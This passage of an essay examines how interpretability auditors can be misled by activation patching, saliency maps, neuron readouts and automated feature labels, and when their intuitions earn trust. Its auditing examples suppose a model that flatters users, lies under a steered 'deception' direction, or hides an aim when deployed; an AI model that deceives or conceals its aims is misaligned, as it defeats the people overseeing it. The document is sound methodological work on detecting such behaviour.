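They measured how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. At 0 percent the patch has no effect, and above 100 percent the model on average prefers the wrong name. For comparison, they also trained a direction in the residual stream, which the heads' signal has to pass through.

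| Location of the patch | Learned direction | Same direction without its disconnected part | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron in layer 8 | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

In the perceptron, patching the learned direction removed nearly half of the preference, but patching the entire activation, which includes that direction, slightly strengthened the preference. Patching the direction without the part that can't influence the output by itself eliminated most of the first patch's effect. In the residual stream, all three patches worked about equally well. If the auditor had run only the first patch in the perceptron, they could have reported that this layer carries information about the order of the names.

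The other case was factual recall in GPT2-XL, a larger model. Makelov and colleagues trained directions that changed the model's output for the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome. Again, the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part, and patching the whole perceptron activation had almost no effect.

This helps to explain an odd result about rank-one edits, which change a fact in a model by slightly altering the weights of one layer. Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that these edits also work in layers where the fact apparently isn't stored, so finding where a model stores a fact doesn't tell engineers where to edit it. Makelov and colleagues showed that for layers 20 to 35 of GPT2-XL, a rank-one edit is nearly equivalent to an intervention along a single direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the intervention almost completely stopped working,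 which means an edit can succeed by activating a dormant pathway.

Such an edit is fine if the aim is to change the fact, as Makelov and colleagues say, since an edit is supposed to alter the model. But its success does not show that the fact was stored where the edit was made. Like Polanyi's cyclist, someone might become very good at editing facts while holding false beliefs about where models store them.

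### Wu and colleagues' reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), including some of the researchers who developed distributed alignment search, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argued that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so even a faithful direction can have a disconnected part. They also argued that if patching along an unexpected direction changes the output, we have learned a fact about the network's geometry.

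Wu and colleagues tried to show with the toy network that Makelov's test would reject a correct answer. Everyone agrees that the network's third hidden value carries the number. Patching from 5 into 1 along that value gives 5, but when Wu and colleagues removed the disconnected part, they got 1.8. They got this result because they left the remaining vector at its shortened length. A patch along a direction normally uses a vector of length one, and rescaling to that length brings the output back to 5, although Wu and colleagues thought it would make the problem worse.

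Removing the disconnected part doesn't fix the test, at least in the toy network, because the misleading direction then also gives 5. The network has a single output, so the correction leaves both directions pointing the same way and the test gives the same result for both. In GPT-2 Small, the perceptron outputs 768 numbers, and the test did distinguish the two learned directions.

Wu and colleagues had better arguments about the experiments. The direction in the perceptron flipped the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases, although the model gets about 92 percent of these sentences right, so they regarded the result as a failure to find anything. They also distrusted the percentage measure. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the measure comes out at about 50 percent even though the model's answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended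 the measure by arguing that several components often share a job, and that three patches of that size could together flip the answer. That is a good reason to notice small effects, but it doesn't show that the perceptron is one of those components.

Wu and colleagues also objected that each direction for factual recall was trained on a single pair of facts, and they expected it to fail on any other pair. A direction trained to turn "Paris" into "Rome" may simply make the model output "Rome". This is a fair objection to the factual recall result, but it doesn't apply to the GPT-2 Small result, which Makelov and colleagues tested on new names, objects and sentence templates.

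The two groups agree more than their titles suggest. Wu and colleagues repeated the search with the same model and also concluded that the perceptron carries hardly any information about the order of the names. Makelov and colleagues conceded that one could describe the perceptron as containing two meaningful directions whose effects cancel out, but they thought this unlikely, partly because they found similar directions after replacing the perceptron's weights with random numbers. An auditor doesn't have to settle what to call the effect. A direction that can change the output under a patch may play no part in an ordinary run, and both groups' evidence is compatible with that.

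### When a part has more effect than the whole

Later work has made it clearer where these effects come from. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, started from a puzzle in published results on the CausalGym benchmark. The directions that distributed alignment search finds typically score two to three times as high as a patch of the whole activation, even though the whole activation contains the direction. Researchers had read such scores as a sign that the method isolates a concept especially well.

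The explanation is fairly simple. Let Δ be the difference between the source and target activations, and let w be the direction in which the output is most sensitive. For small changes, a patch along a unit vector v has the effect

e(v) = (w · v)(v · Δ)

and a patch of the whole activation has the effect w · Δ. If we divide the space into perpendicular directions, their separate effects add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore exceed the whole only if the rest pushes the output back.

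In the (c, d) example, Δ is (2, 0) and w is (0, 1). The effect is 1 along (1, 1)/√2 and −1 along the perpendicular direction (1, −1)/√2. These add up to 0, the effect of the whole patch, but the auditor reported only one of them.

Tanyel and Ayvaz also worked out how large the excess can get. If every pair of inputs has the same sensitive direction, at an angle θ to the average change in the activation, then the best single direction has

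½ (1 + 1/cos θ)

times the effect of the whole. At 45 degrees this is about 1.2, and at 80 degrees about 3.4. The best direction lies halfway between the change and the sensitive direction, so it always includes something the input didn't change, unless the two coincide.

A training objective that keeps rewarding a larger effect will favor directions with exaggerated effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested fourteen models with between 124 million and 32 billion parameters. In one small model processing film reviews, a direction trained in the usual way moved the final answer three times as far as switching the entire review did. When they changed only the objective, training the direction to match the effect of the whole patch instead of maximizing the effect, most of the excess disappeared. The usual objective also produced effects at places inside the models where the whole patch had no significant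 effect.

Schön's imperative mood describes this kind of training well. The researcher says "let this direction be the variable", and the optimiser adjusts the direction until it behaves like that variable. Schön relied on the situation to resist a bad idea, but the situation resists less when a computer can search every direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. An auditor who then picks the direction with the strongest effect is partly selecting for the excess.

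Researchers can search for subspaces without selecting for the intervention's effect. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) splits activations into parts that depend on each other as little as possible, and argues that this avoids the illusion because the parts in Makelov's example depend on each other heavily. It also patches the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues recommended. The argument is reasonable, but researchers still need to check any particular direction.

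Comparing the result with a patch of the whole activation is an easy and obvious check. It is imperfect because patching only some positions leaves the model with a mixture of two inputs. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that, in one model, copying the activations at two words moved the answer about 120 percent as far as switching the whole sentence did. The comparison is still useful because a whole-activation patch isn't trained to give a good result.

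### When removing a component changes nothing

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a component is unimportant because the model still works without it. Suppose that head A normally adds 4 points to the score of the right answer and head B adds nothing, but B adds 3 when A is missing. Removing A then lowers the score by only 1 point and removing B doesn't change it, so an auditor who removes them one at a time will think that neither matters much, even though removing both lowers the score by 4.

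The numbers are invented, but researchers have observed this kind of backup behaviour. As Makelov and colleagues report, McGrath and colleagues showed in 2023 that replacing a whole component can give false negatives, because later components that are normally inactive compensate for it. GPT-2 Small has backup heads for the task with Mary and John. Compensation is often partial, and Rushing and Nanda (2024) found that its extent varies from input to input, so an auditor can't correct for it by a fixed amount.

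Components can also share a function without any of them being a backup. Wu and colleagues tested the attention heads of layer 8 individually for information about the order of the names, and each scored zero. Two heads that Wang and colleagues had singled out scored less than 20 percent even when combined. All the heads together scored much higher, so an auditor testing one head at a time would have missed the information.

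*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates how much patching one site at a time can miss. For one restricted mathematical family of hypotheses, this method can't detect 30 percent of the family's dimensions with two sites, or 71.4 percent with five. These figures describe a family of equations, so they don't measure what share of real mechanisms an auditor would miss, but they suggest that the problem gets worse quickly as more sites interact. The paper's remedy is to run the combined interventions that single-site patching leaves out.

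Even a complete set of components that reproduces a behaviour may not be the only one. Researchers call such a set a circuit, which Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define as the minimal parts of a network's graph that are responsible for a task. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained very small networks on logical functions, which allowed them to list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations.

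These networks are tiny, and a large model might have fewer equally good explanations, or far more. Nobody can list them all to check. But a researcher who stops at the first circuit that works is following Petra's rule. If the purpose is to compress the model, any circuit that works is enough. An auditor who wants to disable a dangerous behaviour by removing one circuit would want to know whether another circuit can also produce it.

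### Turning a move test into a hypothesis test

Neuroscientists have had these problems for much longer, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses their experience to distinguish between a component's causal relevance and its causal role. A component is relevant if changing it changes the behaviour. Its role is the operation it performs, and the same change in behaviour may be compatible with several roles. Information can also be present without having any role, and the number c in the calculation above is an extreme case of this. In human vision, researchers can read the category of an object from activity in many parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object.

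Hu and colleagues recommend identifying a component's role by first stating what operation it is supposed to perform. The researcher then works out where and when an intervention should have an effect, which later quantities should change, and which should stay the same. The intervention becomes a hypothesis test if a rival account predicts a different result.

Suppose an auditor finds a direction that seems to drive flattery, and subtracting it makes the model stop praising weak essays. At least three explanations fit this result. The direction might track whether the user wrote the essay, it might track positive language in general, or subtracting it might damage the model so much that it no longer writes normal feedback.

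The first result pleased the auditor, but it fitted three explanations. The direction might track positive language, it might track authorship, or subtracting it might damage the model generally. To test these, the auditor can subtract the direction while the model summarizes an enthusiastic restaurant review. The summary should become negative if the direction tracks positive language, but hardly change if it tracks authorship. Giving the model a few arithmetic problems with the direction subtracted would help to expose general damage. The auditor can then take the activation along this direction from a prompt in which the user wrote the essay, and patch it into a prompt in which a stranger wrote it. If the direction tracks authorship, and the model uses that information to decide how much to praise, praise should increase.

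Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that shows how combined interventions can work. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons on both sides of the front of its brain show activity that predicts the movement. Each side might maintain this activity alone, the two might hold redundant copies, or each might depend on the other. When Li and colleagues (2016) briefly silenced one side, its activity was disturbed but soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, the activity didn't recover before the waiting period ended. This suggests that either side can maintain the activity and restore it in the other. Someone who had silenced only one side might have concluded that it didn't matter. An auditor can run a similar test on two attention heads by removing each separately and then both together.

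Compensation can mislead in the other direction too. Suddenly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain immediately stops the bird singing, but if researchers destroy the region permanently, the bird recovers its song. The sudden silencing had disrupted other circuits that could still produce the song. Abruptly ablating a component in a model may similarly show how later layers respond to unfamiliar input, rather than what the component used to do. Replacing the component's output with its value from another ordinary input usually disrupts the model less than setting it to zero, though as the (c, d) example shows, even ordinary values can combine into an activation the model never produces.

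Some controls are useful whatever the hypothesis. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style account of deep learning theory, recommends patching unrelated states to see whether they have the same effect, and repeating the test on families of prompts that weren't used to find the component. It also recommends checking that different interventions agree, so that patching a component restores the behaviour and ablating it destroys the behaviour. If the behaviour survives ablation, a backup head may have taken over, so an auditor should look for one before rejecting the hypothesis. Hu and colleagues add that results can depend on the measure and on how the researcher alters the input, so it is worth trying a second measure and a second way of altering the input.

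Hu and colleagues offer principles and examples, but they don't report a trial in which researchers who followed the principles reached better conclusions than those who didn't. The method also depends on which rival explanations the auditor thinks of. If the direction tracks essay length, and the user's essays happened to be longer, every prediction in the flattery example could still appear to confirm authorship. A colleague who doesn't believe the auditor's explanation may be the best source of other explanations to test.

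## How practice on misleading displays trains false confidence

By Schön's account, an auditor gets most rival explanations from a repertoire of past cases. Schön called this seeing-as, because a practitioner sees a new case as an old one before being able to say how the two are alike.

In one of Schön's examples, product researchers were trying to improve a paintbrush with synthetic bristles, which applied paint in lumps. Someone remarked that a paintbrush is a kind of pump. At first nobody could say how the two were alike, but the remark led the researchers to look at the gaps between the bristles, which they came to think of as channels for the paint. Then they noticed that natural bristles curved gently against a surface, while the synthetic ones bent at an angle, which might restrict the flow.

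The researchers could rely on what they knew about pumps. An auditor's stock of cases is less reliable, because each case consists of a display and whatever the auditor decided it meant. If the tool produced the pattern by itself, the auditor has mistaken an artefact for a case. The next display with that pattern will look familiar, and the auditor will probably be surer of it than of the first. An overlearned practitioner overlooks evidence that doesn't fit, but this auditor may never see any, because the tool makes similar patterns whatever the model is doing.

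Even a sound case can mislead when someone applies it too broadly. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, use the bell curve as an example. In two dimensions it looks like a hill, with most of the points near the middle. In thousands of dimensions, nearly all the points lie in a thin shell around an almost empty middle. Model activations also have thousands of dimensions, so people's sense of what a cloud of points looks like is a poor guide to them. According to Leavitt and Morcos, pictures make this worse because a striking graphic makes people feel strongly that they understand, whether or not it is faithful.

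### The salmon in the scanner

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the fish's brain that predicted emotional situations. The analysis tested many small volumes of brain without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5 percent threshold, a thousand tests on noise give about fifty false positives.

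*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the fish as a name for a failure in which someone runs a full analysis on a system known to contain no relevant mechanism and still gets an explanation. The paper demonstrates this by giving random weights to BERT, an early language model. For 300 sentences from film reviews, it finds statistically significant correlations between some of this network's activations and whether the review was favourable. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, also predicts the sentiment better than chance.

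The correlations are weak and, according to the paper, would probably disappear after a correction for multiple tests. The probe result is more troublesome because a random network scrambles the words of a review without erasing them, so a classifier can still find traces of "wonderful" and "dreadful" in the activations. This shows that the information is present, but not that the network works out sentiment, since it has never been trained.

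The paper collects similar results for saliency maps, sparse autoencoders and searches for circuits. The illusions of activation patching suggest that methods that intervene on a network can mislead too.

### Maps of a bird

The best-known of these results is several years older and concerns saliency maps, which colour each part of an image by how much it matters to a classifier's decision. To test such maps, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, took a network that recognises objects in photographs, replaced its weights with random numbers block by block from the top down, and recomputed the map for a picture of a junco, a small bird. If a map depends on what the network has learned, it should degrade as the weights are replaced.

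Two methods, guided backpropagation and a variant called Guided GradCAM, gave maps that hardly changed even when every weight was random. The plain gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel, did change, and so did ordinary GradCAM. With two other methods, the bird's outline survived many blocks of randomisation, so anyone judging by eye would have accepted the map. But when the researchers kept track of which pixels counted for the decision and which against, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost at once.

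Adebayo and colleagues also ran the photographs through an edge detector, a program that doesn't depend on the classifier or its training, and got pictures that looked much like some of the saliency maps. This helps explain why people found the maps convincing, since a bird's outline looks like what a bird classifier should attend to. Leavitt and Morcos complain that such methods gave researchers "the answer we wanted to hear". Someone who had studied a thousand of these maps would have become very familiar with the edges in photographs, but not necessarily with how the classifier worked.

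The verdict on particular methods has softened since then. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the images used. On tasks built so that each picture contains several objects but only one determines the label, guided backpropagation passed as well as the plain gradient did. A method that fails on one set of images may therefore be usable on another, which makes it harder to learn from experience which tools to trust. The paper also notes that the correct map is generally unknown.

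### Neuron 221

Researchers often study a neuron in a language model by reading the sentences that activate it most. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) did this for neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. Among questions from Quora, the top sentences were about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described people pulling things out of pockets and briefcases. Each list would have given an auditor a clear but different idea of what the neuron does.

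To find out how common this was, the researchers had two annotators look for a pattern in sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the top sentences for a neuron, some contained the top sentences for a random direction in activation space, and some were drawn at random. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from but not how the researchers had picked them.

| Where the ten sentences came from | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
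|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random sentences | 14% | 38% | 48% |

An auditor can use Bayes' rule to work out how much to conclude from a pattern. A pattern is about six times as likely in a neuron's top sentences as in random sentences (0.80/0.14), so finding one is good evidence that someone sorted the sentences by something. It is no evidence that the neuron is special, because a pattern is about as likely for a random direction as for a neuron (0.82 and 0.80). A large difference between neurons and random directions would probably have shown up even in these small samples of 25 neurons and 33 directions.

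Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences furthest in any direction tend to be neighbours and share a topic. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of the space, so the neighbours change with the collection. The researchers found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across four collections.

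The annotators saw a real pattern, because the top Quora sentences were about songs. The two annotators mostly agreed, so a second opinion wouldn't have helped. An auditor who worked only with Quora could build a large repertoire of neurons for songs, colours and relationship advice, and colleagues trained on the same collection would confirm those interpretations.

### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

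After a language model labels the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second model usually scores each label by how well it predicts where the feature is active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a good score means that the feature reflects something the model being studied has learned. They trained autoencoders on the Pythia models, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, then did the same after replacing the models' weights with random numbers of similar size.

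In the largest model, the labels for the random versions scored about as well as those for the trained one. Even in a random network, a word enters with the same vector every time, so a feature can respond to that word, and a label such as "the word 'river'" will then be accurate. As a control, the researchers gave the trained model fresh noise in place of each word's usual vector, which left its features nothing consistent to respond to, and the scores dropped almost to chance.

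In the trained models, features in later layers were less tied to single words, while those in the random models stayed simple throughout. The label scores don't measure that difference. They were better at telling trained from random in the smallest models, and Heap and colleagues mention earlier work in which the scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers effectively. An auditor who learned to trust label scores on a small model would therefore have had some reason to, but would be misled by them on a large one.

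### Treating an explanation as an estimate

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes to treat explanations as statistical estimates, which come with uncertainty and which somebody has to test against alternatives. Let q be a question about the network, such as what it would output if someone forced a certain activation to zero. Write A(q) for the network's actual answer and Sₑ(q) for the answer that explanation e predicts. If D measures how far apart the two answers are, the error of the explanation is

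L(e) = E[D(A(q), Sₑ(q))]

which is the average gap over the questions the researcher cares about. The researcher should state what those questions are, say how large the remaining error is, and report every explanation that does equally well instead of picking one.

The simplest alternative explanation to test is that the result doesn't depend on training. Suppose the labels for one layer get an average score of 0.80, where guessing would give 0.50, but the same analysis on twenty random networks gives scores between 0.76 and 0.82. The trained network's score is then within the range of the random ones. If none of the twenty had scored as high as the trained network, the p-value would have been 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Researchers can test different alternatives by randomising one block of the network, shuffling the labels in the data, or using a half-trained copy. Some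 of these tests need no more compute than a single run of the model.

When the paper applied such a test to probes, some discoveries disappeared and the remaining effects shrank considerably. The paper still calls the test a low bar, because a network can outperform its randomized counterparts while several incompatible explanations fit it equally well.

One objection is that researchers need better methods and can do without the statistics. The paper answers that many of the improvements so far have been statistical controls under other names, such as the randomisation test for saliency maps. A more practical difficulty is that the paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses, and most of an auditor's hunches are exploratory. It would be silly to demand a p-value for each hunch, but the cases an auditor collects while exploring stay in the repertoire, and the auditor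 will draw on them later when giving a verdict.

### People who read the displays

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use two common interpretability tools and surveyed 197 data scientists. They found that participants over-trusted and misused the tools, and few could accurately describe what the displays showed.

A display can also make people's predictions worse. Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, gave crowd workers photographs that a classifier had mislabelled. The workers saw the correct label and had to pick, from five options, the label the classifier had given instead. Some of them also saw saliency maps made by three methods. In the first experiment, people without the maps were right 81 percent of the time and people with them 73 percent. In the second, which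 kept the two groups separate, the figures were 73 percent without the maps and 63 percent with them. The experiments involved 150 workers and 3,800 answers.

The maps did most harm when the classifier had confused two similar-looking things or had relied on the background. In the second experiment, accuracy on the lookalikes fell from 84 percent without maps to 66 percent with them. Perhaps workers without a map asked themselves what else the object looked like, which is a good way to guess that kind of error, and the maps distracted workers from doing this. Shen and Huang did not establish the cause, but one possibility they suggest is that the maps may not be good enough. Their workers were untrained, so the result doesn't show what practice would do.

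Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, asked 796 people to compare pairs of models that predict Airbnb prices and pick the more accurate one, using charts of which features mattered. As a control, which such studies often lack, they gave some participants random charts. On the larger set of features, people with random charts chose correctly 60 percent of the time. The figure was 70 percent for people with charts from SHAP, a popular method that divides a prediction among its inputs, and 47 percent for people who saw the weights of a simple linear model.

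The placebo group probably did well because the screen showed each model's error on the example, and choosing the model with the smaller error gave the right answer in 60 percent of cases. The fair baseline for SHAP was therefore 60 percent rather than the 50 percent expected by chance. Without the placebo group, the researchers might have credited the charts with all the difference.

In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), Kaufman, Endres and colleagues ran studies in which 818 non-experts looked at explanations of loan-decision models, some of them biased. The better people understood the explanations, the less they trusted the models, largely because they noticed the bias. That lower trust was appropriate, but trust also rose when the researchers redesigned the display so that people perceived less bias, although the model was just as biased as before. The effect of the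 redesign was about 0.2 standard deviations, compared with about 0.4 for making the model fairer.

The study measured comprehension by asking what the model would decide, which feature mattered most, and which features pushed the decision one way or the other. Someone could answer all these questions correctly from a display without knowing whether the display was faithful to the model. Practice with a tool may greatly improve this kind of comprehension, which an auditor can easily mistake for knowledge of the model.

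### Three researchers and 16,384 features

There is less evidence about experts. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked three interpretability researchers with one to three years' experience to check the labels of autoencoder features from Gemma-2-9b, an open language model. The researchers decided whether each feature's labels fitted the passages that activate it and, if not, whether the labels had missed something or the feature was noise. Each researcher made about 140 to 170 judgements by hand in roughly two hours, and a classifier extended these to the rest of the 16,384 features.

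Kim and colleagues scored the results with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare categories as much weight as common ones. A simple rule based on automatic scores got 0.36. The three experts, each combined with their classifier, did barely better, at 0.40, 0.37 and 0.41. Their judgements by hand had scored 0.60 to 0.65, so most of the loss came from the classifier. Those hand-labelled scores aren't directly comparable with 0.36, because they cover a different selection of features.

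The experts caught between 67 and 87 percent of the noisy features, while the rule caught 10 percent and labelled most of the others well explained. This is some evidence that the experts had learned to recognise noise. But the reference answers came from one of the paper's authors, who consulted a language model's reasoning and looked at the same displays as the experts. The scores therefore measure agreement with another careful reader, and a misleading display may have misled both that reader and the experts. One expert wanted to type in new text to see whether a feature would respond, which could have settled some of these cases, but the system didn't allow it.

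One of the experts also showed how easily a label can supply the "as" in seeing-as. This expert read the summary of the labels before the passages. For one feature the summary was "missing", so the expert searched the passages for things that were missing, found few, and rejected the labels. Later, the expert noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and accepted the labels. This happened with three features. The other two experts formed their own ideas from the passages first and had no such reversals.

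### Whether experts learn when a tool fails

People can learn how their tools fail by using them. Radiologists learn what a smudge on the film looks like, and auditors might learn which feature labels to ignore. In *XALIGN* (2026), a study of a tool for exploring AI explanations, two participants were confident that they would get more meaningful insights with more time. They may be right, but people would feel the same confidence if they were becoming fluent in reading artefacts.

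The discovery of the BERT illusion is better evidence for the reply. Bolukbasi and colleagues began with one collection of sentences, and many neurons seemed to have clear meanings until they tried a second collection. Schön would have predicted much the same, since a surprise during the work made them question an assumption. But more hours with the first collection would only have given them more neurons that seemed to have clear meanings. Using a tool teaches people its failures if their routine includes a check that can expose them, and reading one display after another isn't such a check.

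A blind trial could show whether auditors have learned this. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) reports the nearest precedent, an experiment in which 54 people played quality testers at a company selling dog-breed identification software. They saw photographs, the model's answers and saliency maps, and said whether they would recommend the model. One of the models had a randomised top layer. People firmly rejected that model because it got the breeds wrong. They rarely mentioned the maps, so they reached the right verdict without the skill an auditor would need.

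A trial for auditors would have to hide the model's answers. Suppose an auditor sees 200 feature displays, half from a trained network and half from random copies of it, and judges which kind each one is and how sure they are. If the auditor answers "trained" for 90 of the trained displays and 80 of the random ones, 110 of the 200 answers are right, or 55 percent, which could easily be luck. In ordinary work every display comes from a trained network, so the auditor would never have seen the 80 random displays that look just as good.

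The trial also needs a stronger baseline than guessing. Features in random networks tend to respond to single words, so an auditor could do well by answering "random" whenever a display has only one word. The organisers could make such displays equally common in both sets, or require auditors to score higher than this rule would. They should also include random directions from the trained network. Neuron 221 belonged to a fully trained model, so a test that used only random weights would not detect that illusion.

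The most important comparison is between experienced auditors and beginners. If experienced auditors tell the displays apart more often and are less confident about the ones they get wrong, using the tool has taught them something about its failures. If they do no better than beginners but are more confident, practice has made their judgement less reliable.

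## Which of an auditor's judgements get usable feedback

Years of practice make some professionals more confident without making them more accurate. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career on experiments in which people's intuitive judgements were wrong. Gary Klein, another psychologist, studied experts whose intuitions worked, to find out what they had noticed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) report that they had expected to disagree but agreed most of the time about when to trust an expert's intuition. Their answer depends on the conditions in which the expert learned, so it gives some idea of which of an auditor's hunches to trust before anyone has scored them.

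### How two opposed traditions came to agree

Klein's tradition, naturalistic decision making, grew out of research on chess masters and on officers commanding fire crews. The officers usually thought of only one option, imagined how it would play out in the fire in front of them, and went ahead unless they saw a flaw. Klein and his colleagues had expected them to compare two options before acting.

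Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit had a similar skill. They could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and worked out which signs they were using. Some of these signs had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The nurses' knowledge was tacit, but the blood tests could confirm their judgements.

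Kahneman's tradition, heuristics and biases, goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl. In a 1954 book, Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared forecasts by human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with forecasts from simple statistical models. The models were more accurate in almost every study. Kahneman read the book in 1955, while assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt strongly that he was getting to know each candidate and could predict how they would do in combat. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were nearly worthless, but he felt just as sure about each new candidate, which he called the illusion of validity.

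The two traditions had studied different jobs, so their findings could both be true. Kahneman and Klein explained the difference using Herbert Simon's idea that intuition is recognition, in which something in a situation matches a pattern in memory, which supplies the answer. This works only if the environment contains valid cues, meaning observable things that have a stable relationship to what happens next. The person also needs enough practice to learn those cues, with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

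The nurses had both valid cues and rapid feedback. A sick baby has signs of infection, and test results soon show whether the nurse was right. Stock pickers get plenty of rapid feedback but have no valid cues, because a stock's price already reflects any public information that could predict it. Cues can be valid without making the outcome certain, which is why poker players can become skilled even though the best play often loses.

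Kahneman and Klein also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the expert is right. People tend to feel confident when their information is consistent, even if it is flimsy. An auditor may find that five displays from the same tool are consistent, but all five could share the same fault.

Professionals are often skilled at one part of their job and unskilled at another, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. For example, they suggest that financial auditors may be good at judging hard data, such as accounts receivable, but much worse at judging signs of fraud. This example comes from a colleague's personal communication, so it is weak evidence about accountants. It is still a good reason to assess an AI auditor's judgements one kind at a time rather than ask whether the auditor is an expert in general.

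### The physician who was always right

Feedback can also be quick, clear and misleading. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells a story about a physician in a New York hospital in the early twentieth century who was known for diagnosing typhoid early. The physician thought the tongue revealed the disease, and felt each patient's tongue before making a forecast. The forecasts of typhoid always came true because the physician was carrying the disease from patient to patient on their hands.

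Hogarth calls learning environments like this one, in which feedback is poor, misleading or missing, "wicked". In a kind environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful, and people can connect it with the judgement it concerns. Hogarth and colleagues make the distinction more exact by comparing the setting where people learn something with the setting where they use it. The environment is kind if the information in the two settings matches, apart from random error, and wicked if it differs systematically. The physician learned from patients whose tongues had been touched by an infected hand, but drew a conclusion about what tongues look like before typhoid.

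Their main example is a personnel manager who uses a test to choose job candidates. A manager who hires only people with high scores never finds out how the others would have done. If the new hires also get excellent mentors, they will do well whatever the test measures, and the manager may credit the test. Hiring more people in the same way wouldn't correct either problem.

An auditor who counts a steered output as confirmation is in much the same position as the physician. Suppose the auditor thinks a certain direction in a model's activations represents an intention to deceive, adds that direction on fifty prompts, and feels sure after the model lies on forty-six of them. But adding the direction may have produced the lies, as the physician's hands produced the typhoid, and the auditor has learned nothing about why the model lies when nobody steers it. Other directions might have had the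 same effect, since *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) points out that several features can appear to influence the same behaviour.

The physician could have discovered the mistake by making some forecasts without touching the patients. An auditor can similarly measure the direction in ordinary runs, use it to predict which answers will be lies, and then check those answers against the facts. The fifty steered runs are still good feedback on what adding the vector does to the model. An engineer who wants to steer the model needs that information, but it usually isn't what an auditor needs to know.

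### Four judgements and the feedback they get

An auditor may make all of the following judgements in a single project.

| Judgement | When the answer comes | How clear the answer is | Are there valid cues? | Is there enough practice with feedback? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a prompt edit or an ablation will change an output | Within minutes | Clear | Probably | Yes, if the auditor predicts first |
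| Which component implements a behaviour | There is no answer key | Disputed | Some | Only for predictions that follow from the judgement |
| Whether a research direction is good | After months | Noisy | Weak ones | No |
| Whether a deployed model hides an aim | Perhaps never | Clear only if the model is caught | Unknown | No |

Prompt edits and ablations come closest to meeting both conditions. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler (2015) compare the kindest learning environments to a video game, in which a player who misjudges a leap can immediately try again. Similarly, an auditor who wrongly predicts the effect of removing an attention head loses only a few minutes. The cues are probably stable too, because repeating an ablation on the same prompt gives the same result if the auditor fixes any randomness in word sampling.

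It is less certain that people can learn to predict the result, because later layers sometimes compensate for a missing component, by amounts that vary between inputs. A test like the one with forty components would show whether experienced auditors can predict this better than beginners.

People can also have useful knowledge but apply it inconsistently. Kahneman and Klein describe a study by Goldberg, who asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients as psychotic or neurotic from personality test profiles. Goldberg then fitted a simple formula to each clinician's diagnoses. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on, apparently because a formula treats the same profile the same way every time. If a formula fitted to an auditor's predictions beats the auditor, the auditor may still have tacit knowledge, which the formula applies more consistently.

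Auditors can spoil good feedback through their choice of experiments. An auditor who ablates only the heads that look suspicious won't find out whether the others matter just as often, like the manager who sees only the candidates who were hired. Hogarth and colleagues also describe a "hot stove" effect, in which managers give up on a new process after one bad result and never learn whether they were unlucky. An auditor may abandon a tool after one bad result too.

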